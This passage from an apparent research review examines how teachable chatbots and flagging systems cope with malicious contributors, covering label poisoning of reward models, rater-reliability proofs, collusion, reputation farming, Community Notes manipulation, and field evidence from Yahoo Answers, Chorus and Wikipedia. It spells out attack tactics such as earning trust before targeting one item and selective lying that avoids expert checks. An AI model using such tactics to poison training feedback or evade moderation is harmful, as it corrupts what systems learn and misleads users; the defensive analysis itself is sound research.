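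The method fails if malicious contributors are in the majority, because it then treats their labels as correct and reverses everyone else's. In artificial tests where reliable contributors outnumbered adversarial ones, it found the right direction about 99% of the time. It also outperformed the comparison methods on four simulated control tasks. SafetyMix's equal split between helpers and trolls would be at the limit of what the method can handle, though trolls who swap only some of their labels leave a weak signal in the helpers' favour.

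Reversal would not help against gaslight trolls if the reward model had already learned to agree with them. It might also give malicious contributors a new way to attack. Someone with a negative trust value could start labelling honestly, and the system would reverse their correct labels until it updated that value.

### How many trolls does it take?

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Its experiments swapped a growing share of randomly chosen labels in a set of human preferences, then trained reward models on them and measured the reward margin, the difference between a model's scores for the better and the worse reply. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the margin of a small model, and swapping 33% halved that of a larger one.

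If each troll swaps 80% of their labels and everyone contributes equally, trolls would have to make up about 20% of users to do this to the small model and 41% to do it to the larger one. Accuracy did not fall in step with the margin, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could miss much of the damage. But these swaps were random throughout the data, and attackers who concentrate on one subject may need far fewer swaps.

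### Who gets removed affects what counts as harmful

SafetyMix has a correct label for every text, so a user who often disagrees with the labels must be wrong, but real judgments of harm have no correct labels to check against. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing people whose ratings were highly inconsistent changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

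Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that the inconsistent ratings were skewing the results. If so, removing them may give a truer picture of what people think. But ratings can also be inconsistent because people interpret the same question differently, and those people may share a background or a point of view. A developer who removes them could end up with a model that reflects the remaining group's idea of harm. SafetyMix-style per-user removal carries a similar risk for people who are consistent but in the minority, because it treats frequent disagreement with the pooled data as a sign of malice.

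## When the flaggers cannot be trusted: proofs and simulations

An operator can work out which replies are bad and which flaggers to believe by comparing people's flags, as Huang and colleagues do with votes. Safebot instead gives every complaint equal weight. Most research on untrustworthy flaggers concerns website comments, news stories and fact-checks, so it applies to a teachable AI system only to the extent that the system's users behave the same way.

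### Why flags alone are not enough

Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011), then at Yahoo, set out a simple model in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* Each item, such as a comment or a chatbot's reply, is good or bad, and each rater votes on which it is. Rater i is right with probability ψᵢ, which the operator does not know. A careful person might have a ψ of 0.9, someone who clicks at random has 0.5, and a habitual liar might have 0.1. Raters make their mistakes independently.

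Under this model, the operator can't tell from votes alone which items are bad, however many votes it collects. Suppose the votes on 1,000 replies fit an account in which 900 are good and the raters are right 80% of the time. The votes fit equally well if those 900 are bad, the other 100 are good, and the raters are wrong 80% of the time. In the first account, a rater votes "good" on a good reply with probability ψ. In the second, that reply is bad and the rater is right with probability 1 − ψ, so the rater still votes "good" with probability ψ. Every possible set of votes is therefore equally likely in both accounts.

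The operator therefore needs some outside knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues prove that knowing one rater who is right more than half the time is enough. The operator does not need to know how accurate this trusted rater is beyond that, and the rater does not have to vote on every item. However, a less accurate trusted rater has to vote on many more items. For 95% confidence, one of the proof's conditions requires votes on about 880 items if the trusted rater is right 60% of the time, and about 55 if the rater is right 90% of the time.

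An operator could instead break the symmetry by assuming that most raters are honest or that most replies are harmless. However, a malicious contributor with enough accounts can make the first assumption false.

### Finding the pattern in the votes

Suppose three visitors have each judged four of the library chatbot's replies:

| Reply | Truth | Ana | Ben | Dirk | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
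| "We open at ten" | Good | Good | Good | Flag | Good |
| "Only idiots drive here" | Bad | Flag | Flag | Good | Flag |
| "The lift is by the door" | Good | Good | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| "Ask Mrs Holt, she knows all about that" | Bad | Good | Flag | Good | Good |

Ana and Ben are each right about three replies and Dirk lies about all four. The majority gets two wrong.

The operator can do better by alternately scoring the raters and the replies. A "good" vote counts as +1 and a flag as −1, and the operator starts from the majority's verdicts. Each rater's score is the number of verdicts they agree with minus the number they disagree with, which gives Ana 2, Ben 2 and Dirk 0. Each reply's score is the sum of its votes, each multiplied by the rater's score, so the four replies get 4, −4, 0 and 0. The operator then rescores each rater by multiplying their votes by these reply scores and adding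 the results. This gives Ana 8, Ben 8 and Dirk −8, and the replies then get 24, −24, 8 and −8. All four signs are now correct, because Dirk's negative score reverses his votes and makes his lies count towards the right verdicts. Further rounds do not change the signs.

This is a way of computing what mathematicians call the top eigenvector of a matrix. Let U be the table of votes, with a row for each item and a column for each rater. Multiplying U by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns exchanged) gives UUᵀ, a table that compares every pair of items. Each entry is the number of people who voted the same way on both items minus the number who voted differently. For two different items s and t, the model predicts an average entry of

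κ × q(s) × q(t)

where q is +1 for a good item and −1 for a bad one, and κ (kappa) is the sum of (2ψᵢ − 1)² over all raters. The entry tends to be positive when the items are of the same kind and negative when they are not. The eigenvector uses all these comparisons at once to sort the items into two groups.

The eigenvector does not show which group is bad, because reversing all its signs gives an equally valid eigenvector. Ghosh and colleagues use the trusted rater to choose between the two versions. If the operator knows that Ana is usually right, it keeps the version that agrees with most of her votes. In the example, she agrees with three of the four verdicts.

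Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the share of items this method misjudges is no more than

6 × √(log n × log(4/η) / (c × κ̄ × n)) + 2 / (κ̄ × T)

for n raters and T items. Here κ̄ is the average of (2ψᵢ − 1)², which they call the raters' average competence. The proof gives no value for the constant c, so nobody can use the formula to predict a particular site's error rate. It does establish that errors become rare as raters and items increase, and that incompetent raters slow this down. If each person votes on only a fraction r of the items, the bound grows by a factor of 1/r.

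Simulations gave more practical figures. On a simulated site with 1,000 users, 5,000 items and about 50 votes per item, the error rate fell to zero in at least 90% of runs once average competence reached 0.3, which in this simulation meant that raters were right about three-quarters of the time. On a smaller site with about 15 votes per item, errors also fell quickly to a few percent. But the simulated raters all fit the model's assumptions, with independent mistakes and a fixed accuracy.

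### How much weight each vote deserves

With estimates of people's accuracy from past votes, an operator can judge a new item as soon as votes arrive. Under the model, the best rule gives each rater the weight

w = ½ × log(ψ / (1 − ψ))

and compares the total weight of the "good" votes with that of the "bad" ones. The ratio ψ / (1 − ψ) is the odds that the rater is right. When raters err independently their odds multiply, so the logarithms of the odds add up.

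A rater who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. One who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1, and five such raters who agree have combined odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. The 90% rater therefore outweighs five of them, but not six. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is right 10% of the time has the negative of the 90% rater's weight. Ghosh and colleagues cap the estimates because a rater with a perfect record would otherwise have infinite weight.

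Estimated weights can also make results less accurate than a plain majority vote. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated 40 ordinary workers, 5 experts and up to 40 saboteurs. A weighted vote did worse than a plain majority vote once saboteurs made up about 30% of the workers. Two probabilistic methods stayed accurate up to about 35%, although their results became more erratic. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case without saboteurs in which some raters are experts on only one type of item. The weighting method gives their labels high weight on every item and mislabels the other type, while a plain majority vote does well. A chatbot's users may have similarly uneven knowledge, since someone who is good at spotting insults may not know the correct opening hours.

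### Random votes do more harm than consistent lies

A saboteur who follows the model and wants to do the most damage should vote at random. Competence is (2ψ − 1)², where ψ is the probability of voting correctly, so it is 0 for a random voter and 1 for someone who is always right or always wrong.

1,000 raters who are right 80% of the time have an average competence of 0.36. If 200 of them start voting at random, it falls to 0.29. If those 200 instead lie about every item, it rises to 0.49 and the guarantee improves, because the operator learns to reverse their votes, as happened with Dirk's. A careless user can therefore be a bigger problem than a troll who lies about everything.

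### Colluders who plan their votes together

Ghosh and colleagues next consider b people who ignore the model and coordinate their votes in whatever way does most damage. The bound on the share of misjudged items then grows by

6b / (κ̄ × n)

where n is now the number of honest raters and κ̄ is their average competence. Suppose there are 10 colluders among 1,000 raters, and the other 990 are right 80% of the time. The extra term is 60 / (0.36 × 990) = 0.168, or about 17 percentage points. With 29 colluders it reaches 50 points, and the guarantee is no better than tossing a coin. If the honest raters were right only 60% of the time, 10 colluders would push the bound past 100%, where it guarantees nothing.

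These figures are worst cases that the proof cannot rule out, and the real damage may be far smaller. If everyone votes on every item, the 990 honest raters give the right answer an average lead of 594 votes, which ten colluders have no realistic chance of overturning. But if each honest person votes on only one item in a hundred, an item gets about ten honest votes, and the right answer leads by an average of six. Ten colluders who vote on that item will usually win a plain majority vote. Their power depends more on their share of the votes on the items they target than on their share of the site's users.

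### Earning trust and spending it on one item

The most realistic attack is on a single item. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a spammer may care about only one post. The spammer then has reason to moderate well until the attack, voting honestly on everything else to earn weight to use on that post.

Suppose six people each build up a record of being right 95% of the time and then all defend one advertisement. Their combined weight is 6 × ½ × log 19, or 8.8. An honest rater who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 0.69 but contributes only 0.42 on average, because some of their votes are wrong. It takes about 21 honest raters to cancel out the six. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the chance of error stays tiny as long as attackers are few compared with honest voters. A busy site has enough honest voters, but a chatbot's reply might never get 21 votes.

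Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), from Stanford and the social network X, studied a modern version of this attack in *Gaming Consensus*. On X, volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. This system, Community Notes, publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. It estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so attackers can build rating histories that make their accounts appear to have opposing views. When all these accounts support the same note, the system counts this as broad agreement.

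The researchers simulated the attack offline on real data from January 2025. Among recent notes with below-median scores, fewer than ten extra ratings each could push 7.0% over the publication threshold, using only viewpoints that the simulated accounts had managed to imitate. With a wider range of viewpoints, the figure was 10.7%. The researchers estimated that manipulating one note would cost about $30, mostly for phone numbers to verify the accounts. The simulation covered only the core of X's system and left out its other safeguards, such as a check for accounts that often vote together.

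X has since added a defence that asks some contributors to rate a note and blocks the note if their score differs too much from the overall score. If a system asks only one user in a hundred about a note, an attacker needs about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number of votes into the sample. A chatbot's operator could similarly ask randomly chosen users about a reply before acting on unsolicited flags.

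### A trusted judge can defeat a dishonest majority

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) prove in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that an operator that judges a few items itself can cope even when most raters are dishonest. The result holds even if the dishonest raters collude and know exactly how honest people vote.

The method relies on honest raters roughly agreeing. If they make up at least a tenth of the crowd, they form a group at least that large with similar ratings. There can be at most ten separate groups of that size, so the operator can compare each with its own judgments and keep the best match. Without the operator's judgments, nobody could tell the honest raters from a dishonest group that copied their pattern of voting but applied it to different items.

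The number of items the operator must judge does not grow with the size of the crowd, but the theorem requires many judgments from each rater. Suppose half of the raters are reliable, half the items are good, and the operator will accept an average loss of quality of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without constants and logarithms, the formulas give 200 judgments for the operator and 160,000 for each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say the raters' number is probably not the lowest possible. The theorem also requires the operator to assign items at random, but a chatbot's users see the replies to their own questions.

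Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) propose a more practical test in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*. They measure how often each pair of raters agrees and use the results to split the raters into two groups. To decide which group is honest, they need either one trusted rater or an honest majority. They then combine the suspected group's votes on each item into a single vote, so that a hundred colluders count as one rater. For items that are either good or bad, the method needs at least five honest raters. It also assumes that adversaries do not see how honest people vote, an assumption that would fail on a site that displays its vote counts.

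*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proves a different kind of guarantee. People who intend to help one another can adjust their trust after each interaction and do nearly as well as if they had excluded every manipulator, even if manipulators are a large majority. The guarantee covers how well honest users fare overall, not whether the verdict on any particular item is correct.

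### Detective: a few expert checks each day

Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2018) combine flags with expert checks in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*. In 2017, Facebook introduced a button in Germany for reporting false news and planned to send suspicious stories to fact-checkers, who could read only a few. The researchers' algorithm, Detective, chooses which stories to send. The network blocks a story only after an expert confirms it is fake.

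Detective estimates how often each user flags fake stories and how often they flag true ones. It combines these estimates using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability from evidence. Not flagging also counts as evidence, since a careful reader who sees a story is more likely to leave it unflagged if it is true.

The same calculation works for a chatbot's replies. Suppose 20% of new replies are bad, so the odds that a reply is bad start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. Three people see it:

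| User | Flags bad replies | Flags good replies | What the user did | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | Flagged | 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 |
| Ben | 60% | 40% | Flagged | 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 |
| Cora | 18% | 2% | Did not flag | 0.82 / 0.98 = 0.84 |

The odds that the reply is bad become 0.25 × 9 × 1.5 × 0.84 = 2.8, or a probability of 74%. Cora rarely flags anything, so her silence changes little. If Dirk, who flags 10% of bad replies and 90% of good ones, also sees the reply and does not flag it, the odds rise ninefold and the probability reaches 96%.

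Detective multiplies this probability by the number of people who would still see the item if nobody blocked it, and sends the items with the highest results to the experts. For example, a reply that is 74% likely to be bad and would reach 40 more people takes priority over one that is 95% likely to be bad and would reach only five.

### Why some checks must go to learning about flaggers

Each expert verdict also shows which users were right. If experts have confirmed five replies as bad and Ana flagged four of them, we can estimate that she flags about 71% of bad replies, assuming every rate was equally plausible beforehand. But her true rate could easily be anywhere from 36% to 96%.

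An algorithm that uses only its single best estimate of each flagger's accuracy can keep overlooking a more useful flagger. Suppose one flagger is right 55% of the time, and a new one is either always right or always wrong, with equal probability. The best estimate for the newcomer is 50%, so when the two flag different items, the algorithm sends the experts only the first person's. It never learns whether the newcomer is always right or always wrong, though either answer would let it use the newcomer's flags to settle every case. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that the loss from such mistakes can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

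Detective avoids this by drawing a random value for each user from the range that fits the user's record, then acting as if that value were true. The draw for a newcomer is sometimes high, so an expert checks some of the newcomer's flags. As the record gets longer, the range narrows and the algorithm experiments less. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero in a simplified version of the problem. Under the proven bound, this could take extremely long on a large network, but Detective learned quickly in their simulations.

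Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, which describes a system where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. In simulations, agents that chose partners at random caught almost every liar, with a combined precision and recall score of 1.00. When agents refused to deal with any agent without a good rating, the score fell to 0.07, because low-rated agents no longer got any work on which others could judge them. If a chatbot hides a reply after the first flag, it loses later evidence in the same way, including evidence that the flag was false.

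### Does Detective really survive a majority of liars?

Tschiatschek and colleagues tested Detective on the real friendship network of 4,039 Facebook users, with simulated stories and user behaviour. In each of 100 rounds, users posted 25 new stories, about a fifth of them fake, and experts checked five. Detective did almost as well as a hypothetical algorithm that knew which stories were fake. It remained effective when few users judged stories, and also when most users were adversaries. A version that treated everyone's flags alike got worse as the number of adversaries increased.

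The last result is less impressive than it sounds. Honest users in the simulation were right 90% of the time and adversaries 10% of the time, so both have the same competence, 0.64, as Ghosh and colleagues define it. Replacing an honest user with an adversary therefore removes no information and only reverses the meaning of that person's flags, which a few expert checks reveal. Detective also had many expert checks, 500 in all, while users posted about 500 fake stories.

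An adversary who lies selectively would be much harder to handle. If two honest users with Ana's record flag a bad reply, the probability that it is bad is 95%. Now suppose three attackers, who have each flagged 95% of bad replies and only 5% of good ones until now, also see the reply and don't flag it. The probability falls to about 0.3%. Detective would probably not send the reply to an expert, so the lie would never appear on the attackers' records.

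Detective protects honest contributors much better. Because an expert must confirm every removal, a false flag can't delete a good reply by itself, and the flagger loses some credibility once the expert has checked it. But a false flag still uses one of the day's checks, so a group with a supply of new accounts could keep the experts busy with harmless replies while bad ones stay online.

### Judging raters by the consensus

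Experts cost money, so some systems, including Community Notes, judge raters by whether they agree with the crowd's final verdict. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) runs the published Community Notes code on simulated ratings. The code ignores anyone whose ratings match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time.

This filter worked while bad raters were rare. But when about 12% of raters voted against every note they considered helpful, without coordinating, the system published no helpful notes. The bad raters had shifted the consensus, so the filter no longer classified them as outliers. The threshold may be so far below half because a note needs strong support to be published. When bad raters attacked only notes with a particular political leaning, about 20% of raters were needed to suppress all of those notes, and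 the other notes were unaffected. Polarisation among honest raters could lower the threshold to about 5%.

In simulations by Chard and colleagues, the ratings stayed reliable with a larger share of dishonest raters. Agents that gave all their peers the lowest score did little damage while they were a clear minority. As they approached half of the population, the system classified nearly all honest agents as bad. That system also has no trusted rater, so nothing can correct it once honest raters lose their majority.

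Rewarding agreement can also change how honest people vote. In September 2022, Community Notes began to require a record of agreeing with final verdicts before a person could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the main political divide fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who were active in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint and how they rated notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers conclude that people in the minority moved towards the expected verdict. But Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, so other changes may have contributed.

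Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people whose ratings are predictable once the system has allowed for their viewpoint and usual generosity, so someone who regularly disagrees with the majority can keep their influence. Their method predicted ratings better than X's, but a malicious rater who votes in a steady pattern might keep their influence too.

### Where a teachable AI breaks the assumptions

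All these methods compare people's votes on the same items, and a chatbot may get too few votes to compare. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) proves a guarantee for one such method on the condition that

q² × (ℓ − 1) × (r − 1) > 1

where ℓ is the number of votes per item, r is the number of items each person judges, and q is the raters' average competence. If raters are right 80% of the time and each item gets two votes, everyone must judge at least nine items. If they are right 60% of the time, everyone must judge at least 627. With one vote per item, the most that a reply in a private conversation usually gets, the left side is zero and the condition can never hold.

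Even Community Notes, with over a million raters, runs short of votes. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every test except the main helpfulness score. About a third would have passed that too if they had received enough additional ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

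The assumption that honest raters err independently is also doubtful for a chatbot. Two users who get the same plausible falsehood are likely to make the same mistake, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. Researchers still rely on this assumption. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), for example, uses it to study what happens as the number of raters grows without limit, but extra raters do not help much if they all believe the same falsehood.

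If a developer trains a model directly on people's preferences, a single dishonest person may have far more influence than one vote among many. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses two training methods designed to accommodate people with differing tastes, and proves that users can gain by misreporting their preferences under either one. In an artificial worst-case example, a single person could make a model trained with one of these methods almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody cares about.

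The model of Ghosh and colleagues also assumes that each item really is good or bad, which is why they restrict it to unambiguous abuse such as spam. Offensiveness is often less clear. Ghafouri and colleagues point to decades of research in which people gave answers without having an opinion, or made one up on the spot. Suppose half of a chatbot's users enjoy its swearing and half want it removed. This difference in taste may then be the strongest pattern in their votes, in which case the spectral method would sort the replies by it. The trusted rater, who was only meant to identify which group of replies is bad, would then decide for everyone whether the chatbot may swear. Collecting more votes would make the division clearer but would not determine which side is right.

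## What working platforms and their users show about flagging

Proofs and simulations have to assume how often people flag, how accurately they do it and whether they act alone. Records from websites that have let the public flag content for years can provide some evidence on these points. On most of these sites, a flag gets a post removed but does not change what a machine has learned, so the records are better evidence about flaggers than about teachable systems.

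### Yahoo Answers: how fast and how accurately people flagged

Yahoo Answers was a website where people answered one another's questions. Users could flag any post that broke the rules, and Yahoo's staff checked each flag before deleting the post. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10 million flags from 2012 and 2013 and the activity of 1.5 million users. Yahoo suspended about 9% of these users.

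Users earned no points for flagging, yet 46% of them flagged at least one post. Of the posts that somebody flagged and staff then deleted, half had a flag within ten minutes and 97% were deleted on the day they appeared. These two figures leave out bad posts that nobody flagged, which could have stayed up for years.

Kayes and colleagues call the use of flags "overwhelmingly correct", but they do not give the precision, which is the share of flags that staff upheld. Their evidence is the correlation between how many flags each person submitted and how many of those staff upheld, which was 0.80 for flags on questions and 0.92 for flags on answers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This cannot establish precision, because the correlation would also have been 1 if staff had upheld exactly half of each person's flags.

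The number of valid flags people submitted was almost unrelated to the number they received. Kayes and colleagues take this as a hint that good flaggers do not post abuse themselves, but a correlation near zero supports only the weaker conclusion that an operator cannot tell from someone's flags how that person behaves as a contributor. Similarly, many BlenderBot 3 users who abused the chatbot still voted honestly on its replies.

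### Flags were a poor guide to which users to suspend

About 32% of Yahoo's users received at least one flag, but Yahoo suspended only 16% of those. People who post more also get more flags, so Kayes and colleagues calculated a "deviance score", the number of valid flags a person received minus the number expected for someone who posts that much. If people with 200 answers typically get 6 valid flags, a person with 200 answers and 15 valid flags has a score of 9.

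They also trained a classifier on 29 facts about each user, including flags, followers and the deviance scores of the user's contacts. This table compares the methods, counting Yahoo's own suspensions as the correct verdict:

| Who the rule would suspend | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with at least one flag | 16% | About 60% |
| The 1% of answerers with the most flags | 54% | At most 6% |
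| The 1% of answerers with the highest deviance scores | 65% | At most 7% |
| Everyone the classifier picks out | About 31% | 73% |

(Kayes and colleagues published the first three precisions and the classifier's recall. The other figures follow from these, the suspension rate and the classifier's error rates.)

The classifier's published accuracy was 83%, but a program that flagged nobody would have been right about 91% of users. Yahoo had not suspended roughly seven in ten of the users the classifier flagged. The classifier could help staff decide whose posts to read first, but an operator who let it delete people's lessons automatically would lose a great deal of honest work.

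Some users with high deviance scores were popular. Those whom Yahoo had not suspended received an average of 18 answers per question, compared with about four for typical users. Kayes and colleagues suspect that they asked chatty questions that others enjoyed answering. Their own answers were less likely than a typical user's to win the "best answer" award, so they benefited the site more through activity than through quality. A chatbot's operator may likewise have to decide whether to keep a contributor whose replies amuse most people and offend a few.

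### People flag what they happen to see

About 40% of the suspended users had never received a flag. They had fewer followers than other users, followed fewer people and posted less. Kayes and colleagues think automatic spam detection and paid staff probably caught them.

These users may have escaped because few people saw their posts. Kayes and colleagues measured how many steps separated each flagger from the person flagged, where a follower is one step away and a follower's follower is two. About 75% of flags came from within five steps, compared with about 9% if the flaggers had been random users. When they instead linked people who had answered each other's questions, 94% of flags came from within three steps, compared with about 10% by chance.

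Personal feuds could produce such a pattern, but the chance of receiving a *correct* flag also fell with distance. The simpler explanation is that Yahoo showed people's posts to their followers, who therefore had more chances to object. A chatbot's users do not follow one another, and they see a bad reply only if they ask the question it answers. Few people are therefore likely to see a lesson about an obscure subject, just as few see a post by someone with no followers.

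Readers flag few news comments, even though many people can read each one. *TrollSpot* (Li, Gharibshah and colleagues, 2018) collected nearly seven million comments made through Disqus, a service that runs comment sections for other websites. Users had reported about 66,400 of them, or just under 1%. BlenderBot's users flagged only 0.1% of its replies as inappropriate, but each reply normally had a single reader, so comparing the two rates does not reveal which group was more willing to complain.

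Li and colleagues treated a comment as malicious only if it had at least three reports, because people can report comments by accident, which the researchers admit to having done themselves. They also treated users with no reported comments as harmless. Yahoo's unflagged abusers show why that is risky. A detector trained on such data learns to recognise the people the community already catches, and it may learn to classify everyone else as harmless.

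### A few people do much of the work

The most active flaggers on Yahoo Answers each reported tens of thousands of posts. Volunteers on LinkedIn have taken on similar workloads. KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a security news site, reported that the two owners of a LinkedIn group for sustainability professionals had blocked more than 12,700 suspected fake profiles by early October of that year, or about 46 a day. The group had over 300,000 members, and these two people decided who could take part.

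Heavy flaggers may also differ from everyone else in what they want removed. In *Bystanders and Reporters*, Quint, Theocharis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 699 people who had reported content to REspect!, a German organisation that collects reports of possibly illegal posts, and compared their answers with a survey of 1,353 members of the German public. The reporters were more educated, much more politically active and much further to the left. They also put more weight on protecting people from harmful speech and less on free expression.

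Most reporters had used REspect! only once. A small group of frequent reporters supplied a disproportionate share of the reports, and their political views were more alike than those of the other reporters. When asked why they reported content in general, 35% of respondents chose civic duty and 19% chose advocacy for a cause. Only 18% had reported an attack on themselves, while 39% had reported content aimed at groups they did not belong to.

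Pressing a button in an app takes less effort than visiting a separate website, so people who flag a chatbot's replies may be more typical of the public than the people surveyed. The survey was voluntary, and only 5% to 11% of the people who filed reports each month took part. Still, it gives reason not to treat flags as a vote by all users. If a teachable system refuses whatever resembles flagged content, the preferences of its most active flaggers can determine what everyone else may teach it.

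The survey also shows that a reporting channel can attract attackers. REspect! became Germany's first "trusted flagger", an organisation whose reports platforms must prioritise under European law. After public announcements about trusted flaggers, people attacked its reporting portal and the link to the survey. Quint and colleagues removed 156 fake responses.

### Chorus: sending replies before anyone had agreed to them

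Chorus, a conversational assistant from 2016, was designed to have people check replies before users saw them. It looked like a chatbot, but workers on Mechanical Turk wrote its replies and voted on one another's suggestions. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) describes its first month in public use, when 59 people held 320 conversations with it. Amos Azaria, one of the researchers, later co-designed Safebot.

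Chorus sent a suggestion to the user once 40% of the workers present supported it. But workers arrived one at a time, so to keep responses reasonably fast, Chorus let them send replies without anyone else's agreement when only one or two were present. The first reply still took 72 seconds on average.

This exception gave malicious workers a way past the vote. The researchers found three kinds of worker who caused trouble:

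- Inappropriate workers gave useless answers or insulted people. One responded to a question about backing up a database with a link to a comedy video. Another mocked a user in academia for a "crippling fear of never finding a job". There were only two such incidents, even counting tests before the launch.
- Flirters took too much interest in users' private lives. One falsely claimed that Chorus needed to verify a user's real name. The researchers believe that most of these workers meant well.
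- Spammers performed large numbers of meaningless actions, such as proposing "yeah" again and again or voting for almost everything.

The researchers do not say how many workers were present each time a bad reply got through, so the harm done by the exception is unknown. The ordinary rule also had weaknesses. If proposing a reply counts as a vote for it, then with five workers present a reply needs only one more vote, which a spammer who approves everything will supply. Any of the other four can then send whatever they like. Huang and colleagues saw conversations in which users received a flood of messages, mainly because of such voters.

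A threshold below one half can also let contradictory replies through, because two workers out of five can approve one answer while two others approve its opposite. When someone asked Chorus who should be the Democratic candidate for president, it recommended both Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton.

Chorus workers used a shared board to note facts for those who joined later. Nobody voted on these notes. One worker filled the board with the letter "a" 50 times and "d" 30 times, and another wrote "user is dumb". Workers complained more about spam on the board than about spam in the conversation. The user never saw the board, but a false note could have misled every later worker who relied on it, much as a false entry in an AI assistant's memory can affect its later answers.

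Workers were willing to report one another once they had an easy way to do it. The researchers added an email address to the screen and numbered the conversations and messages so that workers could identify the one with the problem. They then received more reports and found problems faster. A chatbot's operator could similarly attach a record of the reply and who taught it to each complaint, so that users wouldn't have to describe the problem.

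Workers also reported a user who had sent them threats, hate speech and sexual messages over nearly three conversations. He seems to have thought he was talking to a machine. When he realised that people were answering, he apologised and behaved normally. This is only one case, but some people who teach a chatbot insults may also not have considered that a person will receive them. An operator could easily test this by telling the people who teach the chatbot that other users will see their replies.

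### Wikipedia: bots, patrollers and an undo button

Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately and relies on later checks to catch bad ones. Programs called bots automatically undo the crudest vandalism. Volunteers called patrollers read lists of recent changes, and ordinary readers find some of what the patrollers miss. Anyone who sees a bad edit can usually revert it, restoring the page's previous version. In the 2023 study of web-scale poisoning, most reverts came within an hour.

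Reverting differs from flagging because the person who objects also makes the correction. Wikipedia keeps every old version, so another editor can undo a mistaken or malicious revert in the same way. Safebot deletes a reply when a user flags it and invites that user to teach a new one. If it kept the old reply and let other users restore it, a false flag would do less lasting damage.

Patrollers cannot read everything carefully, so Wikipedia also gives them software that highlights edits likely to be damaging. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2020) examined one such tool, RCFilters, on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. The tool highlights an edit when a machine-learning system gives it a score above a set threshold. Edits just above and just below the threshold are almost the same, but the tool highlights only those above it. The study compared these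 edits to estimate how the highlighting itself changed patrollers' decisions.

Patrollers also see signs of who made an edit, and they may be too quick to undo edits by people who seem likely to be vandals. The researchers found that the software's warnings could make decisions fairer to these people, although this depended on which signs patrollers had been relying on. The finding is relevant to any system that judges contributors by their record. Newcomers have not yet built a good record, and an independent assessment of what they wrote can protect them from suspicion.

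### Why people flag, and why they give up

Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, interviewed 25 people who had flagged social media posts within the previous month. The researchers sought out people from groups that receive more abuse, and most participants belonged to one. The interviews can therefore show how flaggers think but not how common each habit is.

Many participants saw flagging as a shared duty. They decided what to flag by their own sense of right and wrong, and few had consulted the platform's rules. They then chose the closest category on the form, so these categories are likely to be rough labels for training a model. A flag for "harassment" may mean only that a person wanted the post removed and had to select a category.

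Friends often asked participants to flag posts. Most participants said they checked the post and decided for themselves, but one admitted, "I might flag the post without even checking it". Ten flags from a group of friends may therefore reflect only one person's judgment. The methods that compare raters assume that raters make mistakes independently, and these friends would violate that assumption without meaning to deceive anyone.

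The same man also said that he sometimes pressed "like" on offensive posts, hoping that they would spread, that more people would flag them and that the platform would act sooner. A model trained on likes would treat his as approval.

Participants were most frustrated when platforms ignored them. Several had received a promise of action but then saw the post stay up for a week or more, which they said made them less likely to flag again. Others could not tell what had happened to the content they flagged. One assumed that YouTube had removed a comment because it disappeared from her screen, but it would also have disappeared if YouTube had only hidden it from her. Safebot, by contrast, responds to a complaint immediately and asks for a better reply, which may be why the third pilot participant found the work so satisfying.

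None of the participants admitted to false flagging, but some knew of victims. One had friends and colleagues who lost their accounts after hostile groups reported them for spam. Another received insulting private messages from someone whose content she had flagged. Most participants thought a platform should not treat all flaggers equally. Some favoured weighting each person's flags by their past reports, but others would have given priority to celebrities because of their large audiences. Giving celebrities priority would make a famous person's account very valuable to an attacker.

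### A text box helps people feel heard

In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) tested which parts of a flagging form make it seem fair. They asked 2,936 American adults to choose and flag one of seven harmful posts, such as one that recommended drinking bleach against COVID-19. Each person saw one of 54 randomly assigned versions of the form, which differed in how detailed the categories and rules were, whether there was a box for comments, and whether the form said that a person or a program would review the flag.

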